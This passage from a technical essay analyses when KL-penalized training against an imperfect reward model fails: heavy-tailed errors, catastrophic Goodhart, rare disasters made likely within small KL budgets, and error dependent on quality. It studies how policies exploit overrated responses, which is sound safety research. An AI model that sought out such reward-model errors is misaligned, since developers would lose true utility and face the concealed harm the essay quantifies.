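The right-hand side grows without limit as x grows, by the definition of a heavy tail, so Z is infinite for every β. Dividing by Z gives every response probability zero, so there is no tilted distribution and therefore no posterior for variational inference to approximate. The penalized objective also has no best policy, because for any policy there is another with a higher value.

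In the power-law example, the reference density is 3/x⁴, so the tilt gives a score of x the weight 3 · exp(x/β)/x⁴. This weight falls until x reaches 4β and then rises forever. A larger β moves the turning point to a higher score, from 40 at β = 10 to 4,000 at β = 1,000, but doesn't prevent the rise.

Some light tails cause the same problem when β is small. For example, Z is finite for the tail exp(−x) only if β is greater than 1, though for a normal distribution it is finite at every β.

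Later theoretical work accepts this result. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, restate Theorem 1 and trace the failure to the average that makes up Z, known as a moment-generating function. Standard arguments that use KL divergence to bound an expected value work only if this function is finite. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) proves guarantees for KL-regularized training with a misspecified model, but it assumes light-tailed noise and leaves heavy tails to future work.

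### One false sentence in a million

With a finite number of responses, Z is always finite and the optimum exists, but it can still be a terrible policy. In the comments on his post *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is "good"*, Buck (2022) suggested that training with a KL penalty doesn't generally cause worse Goodhart problems than best-of-n sampling. A commenter, LawrenceC, agreed only if the proxy reward has no huge upward errors. For example, he imagined a million normal sentences with rewards spread evenly between 0 and 100, plus one adversarial sentence with a reward of 100,000.

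Assume that the reference policy gives every sentence the same probability and that the normal scores are accurate. Keeping only sentences that score above 99 leaves about 10,000 normal ones and the false one. The remaining normal sentences have an average score of 99.5, and sampling from the whole set picks the false sentence about once in 10,000 tries.

If we use a KL penalty instead, the tilt multiplies the false sentence's probability by exp(100,000/β) and a normal sentence's by at most exp(100/β).

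| β | Average score of normal sentences | How often the policy picks the false sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 50.01 | once in 370,000 |
| 21,700 | 50.04 | once in 10,000 |
| 7,235 | 50.12 | half the time |
| 5,000 | 50.17 | 99.8% |
| 100 | 58.2 | practically always |

No β both favors the better normal sentences by a useful amount and keeps the false sentence rare. Favoring a sentence scoring 100 over one scoring 0 by even a factor of e requires a β of 100 or less. At β = 100, the false sentence's probability before normalization is multiplied by e¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³⁴, which overwhelms its starting probability of one in a million. When β is large enough to keep the false sentence as rare as the simple cutoff does, the normal sentences improve by only 0.04 points.

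Limiting KL divergence doesn't solve the problem. The cutoff at 99 uses 4.6 nats. Under that same limit, the policy with the highest proxy reward picks the false sentence about 38 percent of the time. Under a limit of 1 nat, the policy with the highest proxy reward still picks the false sentence 9.5 percent of the time.

The cutoff worked well because it ignored how far above 99 a sentence scored. Cutoffs aren't safe in general, since a cutoff of 100 would have kept only the false sentence. Clipping every score at 100 would also have prevented the damage, but developers would have to know the highest score a sentence could get without error.

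There is a rule of thumb behind the table. If a response has probability q under the reference policy and scores S points above the typical response, it starts to dominate the tilted distribution roughly when

S > β · ln(1/q)

Here S is about 99,950 and ln(1/q) is 13.8, so the crossover is at β ≈ 7,235. For a heavy-tailed score, S grows faster than any multiple of ln(1/q) as q shrinks, so at every β some group of responses is far enough out in the tail to satisfy the inequality. For a normally distributed score, S grows only like the square root of ln(1/q), so the inequality fails once q is small enough.

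When β is small, even a one-point error can outweigh the KL penalty, as in the earlier example of the polite and rude responses. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka et al., 2026) analyzes a similar case, in which an automated judge scores many rare bad responses a fixed margin above the one good response. If the bad responses have a total probability of 1/10,000 under the reference model and the margin is one point, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 gives a bad response 69 percent of the time.

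Yet the judge would look excellent when tested on the reference policy's outputs. A sample of 1,000 has a 90 percent chance of containing no bad responses. If the true score of a bad response is one point below that of the good one, the judge's mean squared error over the reference policy's outputs is only 0.0004. The optimists' premise that the reward is accurate for responses like the reference policy's can therefore be true on average without protecting the trained policy.

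### What the theorems leave open

Theorem 1 can't hold exactly for a real language model, because the model's scores have a maximum. Suppose the power law stopped at a score of 1,000,000. Gaining 15 points would then require at least about 0.0005 nats, so the divergence could no longer be arbitrarily small. The penalized objective would have an optimum again, but at β = 0.1 the optimal policy would put practically all its probability on responses scoring close to a million.

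How much the maximum score helps therefore depends on how large it is compared with β and how rare the responses near it are. A 1,000-token response that averages 2 nats of surprise per token under the reference policy has ln(1/q) = 2,000, where q is its probability under that policy. At β = 0.1, it would have to score about 200 points above normal to dominate, although a large family of similar responses could do so at a lower score. The theorem is a good guide only if the tail stays heavy up to scores of that size. Whether real reward models have such tails is an empirical question, and the two that Kwa and colleagues tested looked mostly light-tailed.

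The theorems also show only that these policies exist, not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues describe them as one family of high-scoring policies among others. They think it more likely that reward and divergence would both keep growing during training with an ordinary penalty, which could allow true utility to grow too.

One obstacle to this failure is that training may never sample an extremely overrated response. Under the power law, a training run that drew two million responses from the reference policy would have only a 0.2 percent chance of seeing a score above 1,000. But training samples from the policy as it changes, so the policy can still reach such responses gradually if moderately overrated ones lead toward them. People may also notice the problem. A person reading outputs would probably miss a response that occurs once in 100,000 samples, but a reward of a million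 would be obvious in any log of the scores.

Some objectives favor low-divergence policies. Kwa and colleagues consider a developer who passes the expected reward through a bounded function, such as a sigmoid, before subtracting the KL penalty. Once the expected reward is very high, raising it further adds almost nothing to the objective, so a policy can improve only by reducing its divergence. With a heavy-tailed reward, it can reduce divergence without giving up any expected reward. All the near-optimal policies therefore stay close to the reference policy and are hardly more useful than it.

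A policy can also gain a lot of reward for little divergence without any training. Zhang and colleagues describe a selector that usually picks one of n draws at random but occasionally picks the highest. A policy that applied this to responses would return the best of n with probability 1/ln n and an ordinary response otherwise. Its divergence from the reference policy is less than 1 nat for every n. With the tail exp(−√x), it gains about 15 points when n is a million and about 29 when n is a trillion. The gain has no upper limit, but doubling it here takes a million times as many draws, so computing power would limit the gain long before the KL budget did.

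## How bad the true outcome can get within a KL budget

Under catastrophic Goodhart, true utility is about the same as it was under the reference policy. The stronger claim that a policy very close to the reference policy can be arbitrarily harmful needs an extra assumption about how bad the worst outcomes are. But at the KL budgets developers use, a policy can do serious damage even without that assumption.

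### When true utility is light-tailed

By Theorem 2, if the true utility V is light-tailed under the reference policy, any limit on the KL divergence also limits the average of V. As the divergence goes to zero, this average returns to its value under the reference policy. Kwa and colleagues prove this by showing that the policy that raises V most for a given divergence is a distribution tilted by V instead of the proxy reward. A slightly different argument gives an explicit bound. *TeamTR* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning groups of language-model agents, uses it for bounded quantities.

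Shift V so that its mean under π₀ is zero. For any λ > 0, let π_λ be the reference policy tilted by exp(λV). Then

KL(π‖π₀) = KL(π‖π_λ) + λ · E_π[V] − ln E_π₀[exp(λV)]

The term KL(π‖π_λ) is never negative, so dropping it and rearranging gives

E_π[V] ≤ KL(π‖π₀)/λ + (1/λ) · ln E_π₀[exp(λV)]

If V is light-tailed, the right-hand side is finite for small enough λ. The last term goes to zero as λ does, because V has mean zero. So if we set λ = √KL, the whole bound goes to zero as the KL divergence goes to zero.

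For an exact rate we need to know more about the tails. V is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ if ln E[exp(λV)] ≤ λ²σ²/2 for every λ, positive or negative, which means that neither tail is heavier than that of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The bound is then KL/λ + λσ²/2, which is smallest at λ = √(2·KL)/σ. Repeating the argument for −V gives

|E_π[V] − E_π₀[V]| ≤ σ · √(2·KL)

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, uses this inequality to explain why measured reward gains grow roughly with the square root of the KL divergence. He treats it as a limit on improvement that no algorithm can exceed, but it equally limits how much worse the true outcome can get.

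The million-point policy from the power-law example had a divergence of 0.0003 nats, so it can change the average of a sub-Gaussian V by only about 0.02σ. The limit is 1.4σ at 1 nat and 4.5σ at 10 nats, in either direction. These limits are exact if V is normally distributed, in which case a policy that used all 10 nats to lower V would be as bad on average as the worst response in about 260,000 from the reference policy. For tails between normal and exponential, Mroueh adds a term c·KL to the bound, where c is a scale parameter of the tail. If c equals σ, 10 nats allow a change of up to 14.5σ.

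Kwa and colleagues define a heavy tail using only large positive values, so a utility can count as light-tailed however bad its worst outcomes are. In that case, Theorem 2 shows only that V can't rise much. Corollary 1 likewise puts the final utility "no higher than" the reference policy's. Showing that V can't fall much either requires its lower tail to be light too. This is hard to check because, as Mroueh points out, developers may know the tails of the proxy reward but not those of the true one.

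### Harm that needs a growing budget

Some results that sound much worse assume unlimited divergence from the reference model. El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe an "infinite" Goodhart effect, in which the true goal falls without limit as selection for the measure gets stricter. In their construction, the measure's error has the same mean and variance at every level of the goal, but its tail is heavier where the goal is lower. The highest scores therefore come more and more from the worst outcomes.

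Optimization can be modeled as keeping only the top-scoring share α of the options, which gives a KL divergence of ln(1/α) nats from the reference model. In this model, the average true outcome can fall without limit only if the divergence also grows without limit. If the true outcome is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ, keeping the top one in a million gives a divergence of 13.8 nats and can lower the average by at most 5.3σ.

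Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call the effect strong when the goal falls to its minimum, but that minimum may not be far below the reference average. In their example, the goal is exponentially distributed with mean 1, so it can't go below zero. Their formulas imply that under strict selection, the average goal roughly equals the share of options kept. Keeping one in 22,000 uses 10 nats of KL and leaves an average of about 0.00005. That is a loss of nearly everything the reference policy provided, or about one standard deviation.

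### A heavy lower tail

True utility V can become arbitrarily bad at a tiny divergence only if V itself has a heavy lower tail. The heavy-tail construction then works on −V. If losses exceed x with probability 1/x³, the 0.0003 nats that raised the average score by 15 points in the power-law example can lower average utility by 15 points, and larger drops can require even less divergence.

If the error is heavy-tailed too, utility and error can each rise, fall or stay finite at an arbitrarily small KL divergence, depending on which extreme combinations of the two exist among the responses. Predicting the outcome then requires assumptions about how error and utility vary together and how training searches.

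For training to favor harmful responses, the reward model must also give them good scores. Because U = V + X, a response that does a million points of damage gets a good score only if the error is more than a million. An ordinary reward model could make an error this large. Suppose it scores plans from 0 to 1 by how convincing they look, and a convincing plan does a million points of damage. If the plan scores 1, the error is 1,000,001.

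In this example the proxy reward is bounded, while utility and error both have huge extremes. Kwa and colleagues consider this combination possible but unusual, and don't expect it in practice. It seems less unusual for harm, since any reward model whose score doesn't depend on the size of a disaster would produce it. Training would neither favor nor discourage the largest disasters, because they would score no higher or lower than other convincing plans. Light-tailed scores are therefore poor evidence that losses are light-tailed.

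### How likely a rare event can become

Most real harms have an upper limit, so heavy tails may be the wrong worry. A policy could also do great damage by making one bounded but terrible event common. The optimists' second premise, which Cohen and colleagues also state, is that a small KL divergence keeps such an event rare. But in an earlier example, a KL divergence of about 0.15 nats was enough to raise the probability of a catastrophe from one in a billion to 1 percent. A short calculation gives the highest probability that a given KL budget allows.

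Let q be the event's probability under the reference policy and p its probability after training. The smallest KL divergence that allows this change is

p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln( (1 − p)/(1 − q) )

A policy reaches this minimum by multiplying the probabilities of all responses in the event by one factor and those of all other responses by another. Setting the expression equal to the budget and solving for p gives the largest probability the budget allows.

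| KL budget (nats) | q = one in a million | q = one in a billion | q = one in a trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 9.5% | 5.9% | 4.3% |
| 10 | 76% | 52% | 39% |

As a check, suppose q is one in a billion and p is 0.68 percent. The left-hand term is then 0.0068 · ln(6,800,000), or 0.107, and the right-hand term is about −0.007, for a total of 0.1 nats. If p is 51.6 percent instead, the terms are 10.35 and −0.35, for a total of 10 nats.

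The KL budget matters far more than the safety of the reference policy. With a budget of 10 nats, an event that the reference policy produces once in a billion responses can reach a probability of 52 percent after training. Making the event a thousand times rarer under the reference policy lowers that ceiling only to 39 percent. To guarantee that it stays below 1 percent, the reference policy would have to produce it less than once in 10⁴³⁷ responses. Developers could shrink the budget instead, but keeping a one-in-a-billion event below one in a million requires a budget of 0.000006 nats.

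Making an event certain takes a KL divergence of −ln q, where q is the event's probability under the reference model. *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence* (2018) explains that once the budget exceeds this amount, an upper bound on the event's probability is uninformative. For the one-in-a-billion event, the amount is 20.7 nats. Cohen and colleagues used budgets of 10 and 20 nats per episode in their experiments, and 20 nats would allow such an event up to 97 percent of the time.

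KL divergence constrains rare events weakly because it is an average. In the 0.7 percent case, the event has become nearly seven million times more likely, but that ratio enters the average in fewer than one draw in a hundred. Birrell, Dupuis and colleagues (2019) explain in *Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events* that KL divergence controls only the mean of the log-ratio, whereas bounding rare events requires control over all its moments. Atar, Chowdhary and Dupuis (2013) had already concluded in *Robust bounds on risk-sensitive functionals via Rényi divergence* that the standard inequality between averages and KL divergence isn't useful for rare events. The relative error in a probability is usually what matters for such events, and it can be a factor of a million even when the absolute difference is tiny. A density-ratio cap limits that factor directly.

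The same weakness affects the sub-Gaussian bound. Suppose that V is −1,000,000 once in a billion responses and zero otherwise. Its standard deviation is only 32. If we used that as σ, the bound would imply that 0.1 nats can lower the average by at most 14 points, but the average can fall by 6,800. The bound still holds, because V is bounded and therefore sub-Gaussian, but it requires a σ of at least about 155,000. Someone who estimated σ from a million sampled responses would almost certainly see only zeros and conclude that σ was zero.

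Whether training reaches these ceilings depends on the reward. Kwa and colleagues imagine a policy that can adjust the true quality of its responses, how often it exploits the reward model, and how high each exploit scores. Under a KL cap, once exploits score very highly, the policy loses less reward by letting quality fall than by exploiting less often. They therefore think true utility will likely end up near the reference policy's.

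Suppose quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point, and the reward model overrates one response in a billion by 1,000 points. A policy that used its whole KL budget of 10 nats to improve quality would gain 4.5 points of true utility. The policy with the highest proxy reward under the same budget instead gives an overrated response about 52 percent of the time and improves its other responses by only 0.02 points. That makes the model useless if the overrated responses are mediocre, and disastrous if they are dangerous.

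### Events with probability zero

The one exception is when q is exactly zero. Any positive p then makes the divergence infinite, so the event stays impossible under every finite budget. Cohen and colleagues see this as a reason to prefer KL divergence to total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. A total-variation limit of 0.01 would let a policy do something 1 percent of the time that the reference policy never does.

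The exception applies to almost no language model. A standard model exponentiates its scores for the possible next tokens to get probabilities, and an exponential is never zero, except through rounding. Some systems sample only from the most likely tokens, which gives the rest a probability of zero, but these zeros enter the KL divergence only if developers compute it from the truncated probabilities. Bayesian imitators also avoid exact zeros, because they can't be certain what a person would never do. Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator that can assign zeros, but it sometimes has to ask for help instead of acting, and nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of it.

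A very small probability under the reference policy can stand in for zero only when it applies to one exact text. If a particular 1,000-token string averages 10 nats of surprise per token under the reference policy, a 10-nat KL budget allows the trained policy to produce it at most 0.1 percent of the time. But a harmful behavior is rarely limited to one string. Instructions for making a poison can be phrased in countless ways, and the relevant probability is the sum over all of them.

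Developers can also reduce an outcome's probability to zero with restrictions outside the model. An agent without access to a bank account can't transfer money from it, whatever tokens it produces. The lack of access prevents the transfer, and the KL penalty adds no further protection.

### Many responses

Even a probability that looks negligible for one response may not be negligible for a widely used model. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that deployed models handle billions of queries a day. If query i produces a bad output with probability pᵢ, the chance of at least one bad output is

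1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) ··· (1 − pₙ)

If each response from the reference model has a one in a billion chance of causing a disaster, a billion responses have a 63 percent chance of causing at least one. If training uses a KL budget of 0.1 nats per response to raise the rate to 0.7 percent, the chance of at least one disaster is 99.9 percent after only a thousand responses.

A budget for the whole deployment is much stricter, but it doesn't solve the problem either. Over a billion episodes, the reference policy already has that 63 percent chance of at least one disaster, so a policy that can coordinate across episodes needs only 0.46 nats in total to make one certain. A policy with no memory between episodes could raise the chance of disaster in each episode to five in a billion. That would make at least one disaster 99.3 percent likely and use about 4 nats over the deployment, or four billionths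 of a nat per episode, which is too small a drift for any developer to notice.

Averaging the divergence over prompts also hides risk. Jones and colleagues point out that the danger often comes from the few queries most likely to elicit the undesired behavior. An average divergence of 0.1 nats could mean 10 nats on one prompt in a hundred and none on the rest. On those prompts, the probability of an event could rise from one in a billion under the reference model to 52 percent.

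Developers also have to know q to use any of these bounds, and ordinary testing can't establish it. If 1,000 test responses contain no failures, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.3 percent. Jones and colleagues get further by measuring how likely each query is to produce the behavior, even when the sampled response doesn't show it, and extrapolating from the riskiest queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk of misuse over 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86 percent of the time. Developers could apply the same method to the trained policy, which would usually tell them more than a bound calculated from q and the KL budget.

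## When the penalty works: light tails and independent errors

A KL penalty can work well even when the reward model makes large errors, provided the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, so that a bad response is no more likely to be overrated than a good one. Lowering β then raises the true utility. Theorem 4 of Kwa and colleagues shows that this gain can be unlimited. If U = V + X, V and X are both light-tailed, V has no upper limit, and U has a continuous distribution, then the average true utility V under the optimal policy goes to infinity as β goes to zero.

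The theorem as stated omits the condition that V and X must be independent under the reference policy, but the paper's discussion of its assumptions makes this clear. The last step of the paper's short proof seems to assume that the average of V is infinite. A different argument, not in the paper, proves the theorem more directly.

### Why the error drops out

If V and X are independent, the reference policy's probability of producing a response with utility v and error x is a product, p(v) · q(x). The tilt multiplies it by exp((v + x)/β), which is also a product. So the whole expression splits in two:

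p(v) · q(x) · exp((v + x)/β) = [p(v) · exp(v/β)] · [q(x) · exp(x/β)]

The left-hand bracket is exactly what training on a perfect reward would give at the same β. The error has its own bracket and doesn't affect the utility. As β falls, the left-hand bracket shifts weight toward higher v, so the average of V rises toward its maximum, or without limit if V has no maximum.

For example, suppose half of the reference policy's answers are correct, and each correct answer is worth one point. One answer in ten has a confident tone, regardless of whether it is correct, and the reward model gives those answers one extra point. At β = 0.5, the tilt multiplies the odds of each feature by e², or about 7.4. The share of correct answers rises from 50 to 88 percent, as it would with a perfect reward, and the share with a confident tone rises from 10 to 45 percent.

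The error still uses up divergence. In this example, the shift toward correct answers uses 0.33 nats and the shift toward a confident tone uses 0.41. At a fixed β, the shift in tone makes no difference to V, but under a KL budget it leaves less divergence for real improvement.

The theorem's stated condition on the tails is also slightly too weak. The tail exp(−x) counts as light, but with it no optimum exists when β is 1 or less, so β can't go to zero. The argument works at every β only if the tails fall faster than every exponential.

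### Normal distributions

Tilting a normal distribution with standard deviation σ by exp(v/β) raises its mean by σ²/β without changing its shape. The KL divergence from the original is σ²/(2β²).

Take V with a standard deviation of 1 and an independent error X with a standard deviation of 2, so that most of the variation in the score is error. At β = 0.5:

- V rises by 1/0.5 = 2 points, using 2 nats.
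- X rises by 4/0.5 = 8 points, using 8 nats.

The policy has drifted 10 nats, and its proxy reward has gone up by 10 points, of which 2 are real. A perfect reward would have bought 4.5 points of true utility with the same 10 nats. More generally, the gain in V at a given KL divergence is

ρ · σ · √(2·KL)

where σ is the standard deviation of V and ρ is the correlation between U and V, here 0.45. To gain 4.5 points with this reward model, the policy would have to drift 50 nats. So a bad proxy is expensive, and anyone who takes the score at face value will overestimate the improvement fivefold, but more optimization still gives more of what the designers want.

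The forum post *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (2023), by Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa, starts from this case. Thomas writes that he used to take Goodhart's law to mean that any imperfect proxy fails under hard enough optimization. Then he saw the calculation for normal distributions, in which each extra unit of proxy brings a fixed amount of extra value. He later came to think this calculation was too optimistic, partly because many real quantities have heavier tails than a normal distribution.

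The normal case can also handle errors that depend on quality. If U and V are jointly normal, the tilt changes the average of V by

Cov(U, V)/β

where Cov is the covariance under the reference policy. The next table keeps the same standard deviations and the same 10 nats, and varies the correlation between error and utility.

| Correlation of X with V | Change in proxy reward | Change in true utility |
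|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | +11.8 | +3.4 |
| 0 | +10 | +2 |
| −0.25 | +8.9 | +1.1 |
| −0.5 | +7.7 | 0 |
| −0.75 | +6.3 | −1.6 |

True utility falls only in the last row, where the reward model overrates bad responses so much that its scores are negatively correlated with true utility. Developers could detect this before training by having people rate a sample of the reference policy's outputs and comparing the ratings with the reward model's scores. If scores and utility were jointly normal, this simple test would be enough to predict whether training would help.

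In general, if λ = 1/β, the derivative with respect to λ of the average of V under the tilted distribution is the covariance of U and V under the optimal policy at that β, rather than the reference policy. As β falls, average true utility keeps rising as long as this covariance is positive. Overoptimization begins when it turns negative. For jointly normal variables, the covariance is the same at every β, so one test is enough. When the error is independent of V, the covariance equals the variance of V, which can't be negative. In other cases, it can change sign as β falls.

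### Selecting for high scores

In Theorems 5 and 6, optimization means keeping only the reference policy's responses that score at least t, with no penalty for divergence. Kwa and colleagues suggest that this could describe an agent that picks at random among acceptable actions. The outcome also depends on the tails here, so the problem with heavy-tailed errors is not specific to KL divergence.

Theorem 6 covers light tails. Suppose V and X are independent, and the probability that X exceeds t + 1, divided by the probability that it exceeds t, goes to zero as t grows. If V has a finite mean and no upper bound, its average among the responses kept goes to infinity. V can otherwise have any tail.

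The proof compares mediocre responses with better ones. If the threshold is 10, a response with a utility of 3 needs an error of at least 7 to reach it, and a response with a utility of 4 needs at least 6. If the error X is normal with a standard deviation of 1, an error above 6 is about 770 times as common as one above 7. This ratio grows without limit as the threshold rises, so it eventually outweighs the rarity of the better responses. The same comparison works at any level of utility.

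Exponential errors are the boundary case, because the ratio never changes. El-Mhamdi and Hoang consider quality spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the error is exponential with a mean of 0.1, the average quality of the responses kept rises from 0.5 to 0.90 by the time only the top tenth remain, then stays at 0.90 however strict the selection. With a KL penalty, average quality also approaches 0.90 as β falls toward 0.1, and at 0.1 there is no longer an optimum.

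With normal errors, they find only a very weak form of Goodhart's law. The correlation between score and quality among the selected options falls to zero as selection gets stricter, but if the errors are a tenth as large as the differences in quality, it stays useful until fewer than about one in 5 × 10²¹ options is selected.

Theorem 5 covers the heavy-tailed case. It assumes that X is subexponential, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed. This means that when two independent draws of X have a huge sum, it is almost always because one of them is huge. The theorem also assumes that V has a finite mean and a tail lighter than that of X by more than a factor of t. Under these assumptions, the average of V among the responses kept approaches its average under the reference policy as t grows.

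The proof divides the possible values of V into four ranges:

- *Very low V.* These responses were rare to begin with, and they need an even larger error to pass.
- *Ordinary V.* The tail of X is so flat that passing the threshold barely depends on V. Under the power law 1/x³, for example, an error above 99 is only 3 percent more common than one above 100.
- *V and X both fairly large.* This is much less likely than one enormous error.
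- *V close to t by itself.* V has the lighter tail, so this is too rare to matter.

Only the ordinary range is left with any real weight, and there the selection has hardly changed anything.

The table illustrates both theorems for a normally distributed V with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One column uses the power-law error from earlier, and the other uses a normal error with the same mean and standard deviation.

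| Threshold on U | Average V, power-law error | Average V, normal error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 56 |

The heavy-tailed error looks slightly better up to a threshold of 3, which about one response in ten passes, so a team that tested its reward model only with mild selection would see no sign of a problem.

Kwa and colleagues ran a similar test using best-of-n sampling on synthetic distributions, with n up to 65,536. V had twice the standard deviation of X in all but one case. With normal errors, the utility of the chosen sample kept rising as n grew. With log-normal or Student-t errors, which are heavy-tailed, it usually rose at first and began to fall around n = 100 or 1,000, though in one of the six combinations it peaked near the end of the range. With errors from the Lévy distribution, whose tail is so heavy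 that it has no finite mean, selection never helped noticeably.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also studied log-normal errors numerically and saw the goal rise, fall and then rise again. They couldn't prove this pattern, and they warn that the computation may be unreliable. Since log-normal errors are subexponential and the goal in their study was bounded, Theorem 5 implies that any second rise must eventually reverse.

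The result depends on how heavy the error's tail is compared with V's. If V's tail is sufficiently heavier, the two can swap places in Theorem 5, and nearly all the selection then goes into V. Thomas and Kwa apply this to a plan for getting alignment research from an untrusted AI by sampling documents and keeping those that people rate highly. If the quality of these documents is light-tailed, the raters' errors must not be heavy-tailed. The errors can be heavy-tailed if quality is too, as long as their tail isn't much heavier. Nobody knows whether quality is light-tailed or heavy-tailed, so Thomas and Kwa recommend aiming for light-tailed errors.

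### What independence guarantees

If the error is independent of V, selecting for a high score can't lower the average of V, however heavy the tails are. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* (2023), the technical follow-up to the forum post, proves this by considering any fixed error x. Passing the threshold t then means that V is at least t − x, and keeping only the higher values of V can't lower its average. The factorization gives the same result for the KL penalty whenever the optimum exists.

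*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes how optimization goes from useless to "actively harmful" as the error's tail gets heavier relative to the goal's. When errors are independent, "harmful" means that the goal falls from the best value it reached under moderate selection back toward its value with no selection. Thomas and Kwa explained in the comments that they wanted to show that optimization can fail even when the error is independent of utility.

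Independence makes harm impossible, and together with light tails it makes success certain. Unfortunately, almost nobody defends the independence assumption as realistic.

Thomas and Kwa don't expect the error X to be independent of the true value V. They expect ambitious plans to have larger effects, good or bad, and to be harder to evaluate, so the spreads of V and X should grow together. Sometimes the dependence could help, since a formal proof, for instance, is both valuable and easy to check. The best case for independence as a rough approximation comes from Kwa, who argued in the comments that some features make a plan good, while others, such as sophisticated words and an optimistic tone, raise its rating without making it better, and that there may be little connection between the two.

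One reviewer of the post found this implausible. A proxy usually tracks the goal in the ordinary conditions that led people to choose it, and is unrelated or even opposed to the goal elsewhere. For example, smiling faces are a sign of happy people, but not in a world full of lifelike smiling dummies. A competent judge can tell a good research proposal from a bad one, unless the proposal manipulates the judge in ways the judge can't detect. The reviewer did not expect such effects to behave like random noise. That doubt seems justified, because a reward model's worst mistakes come from particular features of responses, and those features usually affect quality too.

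### When errors depend on quality

Independence can't be replaced by the weaker assumption that the error averages zero at every level of quality. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* constructs a counterexample for any V with a finite mean and no lower limit. The error is equally likely to be positive or negative, and its size grows very fast as V gets worse. Strict selection then drives the average of V to minus infinity, as in the "infinite" Goodhart effect of El-Mhamdi and Hoang.

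The weaker assumption isn't enough even with light tails. In a footnote, Kwa and colleagues let V be normal with standard deviation 1. When V lies between −1 and 1, the error is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. Otherwise there is no error, so the only difference from the independent case is that the reward model is exactly right about the very good and very bad responses. They say that the average of V among the responses kept then goes to 0 as the threshold rises, whereas it would go to infinity with independent errors.

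The limit appears to be 1. For a high threshold t, nearly all the responses that pass have V between −1 and 1, because a normal error with standard deviation 2 reaches t far more often than V does. Within that range, a higher V makes passing more likely because the response needs a smaller error, only t − 1 when V = 1. This advantage grows with t, so the responses that pass concentrate near V = 1. Their average V is about 0.57 at a threshold of 10, 0.89 at 40 and 0.96 at 100.

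The correction doesn't weaken their point. The limit is finite whether it is 0 or 1, and it is finite because the reward model is more accurate. In the independent case, strict selection reached excellent responses only because the reward model overrated them as much as it overrated mediocre ones. A KL penalty with β going to zero has the same limit of 1.

True utility can also fall well below its starting point with light tails throughout, if the error occurs only among the worst responses. Let V again be normal with standard deviation 1, and let the reward model's score equal V for every response with V above −3. Below −3, the score is twice the size of the harm, so a response with V = −4 scores 8. Manipulative answers that become more convincing as they become more damaging could fit this pattern. Only one response in 740 from the reference policy is this bad, and the correlation between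 proxy and true utility is 0.94.

| β | KL divergence (nats) | Average proxy reward | Average true utility | Responses with V below −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 3% |
| 1 | 2.5 | 3.5 | −0.9 | 42% |
| 0.5 | 9.3 | 8.6 | −4.3 | 99.7% |

As β falls, true utility rises until a little below β = 2 and then collapses. By β = 0.5 it is about as low as any policy could push it with 9.3 nats of KL divergence, since the bound for a normal V allows a change of 4.3. At the same β, optimizing the reward model with independent errors raises true utility by 2 points, although that model's correlation with true utility is only 0.45. So correlation under the reference policy is a poor guide to whether a KL penalty will work, though it can support a guarantee when developers limit chi-squared divergence instead. Testing might also miss the problem, because about one in four samples of 1,000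 responses would contain no response below −3, and the reward model would then look perfect.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang built a small simulation with the same pattern. A recommender system suggests content to a user whose tastes drift toward whatever they have already seen, and the measure used to choose the system underestimates that drift. They sampled 100,000 versions of the system, which differed in how strongly they adjusted to feedback. Across these versions, the measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the user's real satisfaction. The highest real satisfaction of any version was 56,539, but the version that the measure ranked first reached only 986. The errors looked heavy-tailed, so the simulation doesn't isolate the effect of dependence, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't regard it as compelling evidence about practice. They use it to argue that feedback between an algorithm and its users can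 create large errors that tests on fixed data won't detect.

The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested looked light-tailed, yet Gao's team had seen overoptimization. Kwa and colleagues also use dependence to explain this, suggesting that responses with large errors may have features that people actively dislike. They mention other possibilities, including that the reward models Gao's team used had heavier tails than the ones they tested.

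### A guarantee that doesn't need independence

There is a way to do without independence, at the price of a different assumption. Suppose the error never differs by more than w points between any two responses. Judge each policy by its average true utility minus β times its KL divergence, which is what training would maximize if the reward were perfect. Replacing V by U changes the comparison between any two policies by at most w, so the policy that is best for U is within w points of the best possible. The reference policy is one of the alternatives, and its divergence is zero. It follows that

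average V after training ≥ average V before + β · KL − w

If w is 0.5, training can't lower average true utility by more than half a point, and a policy that has drifted 10 nats from the reference model at β = 0.1 must have raised it by at least half a point. These bounds hold regardless of the tails or any dependence between error and quality.

*Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* relies on an assumption of this sort, a pointwise limit on the model's error. Its guarantees cover algorithms that learn the reward while acting, and they weaken as that limit loosens. The paper leaves to future work the case where developers know only the size of the errors on the policy's own outputs.

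A pointwise limit on a reward model's error is a strong requirement because it must hold for every response, including those that the reference policy gives once in a billion times. No amount of ordinary sampling can confirm that it does. Clipping the scores doesn't guarantee such a limit either, because a convincing but disastrous plan can have an enormous error even when its score is bounded.

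## When the reference model only imitates the people we trust

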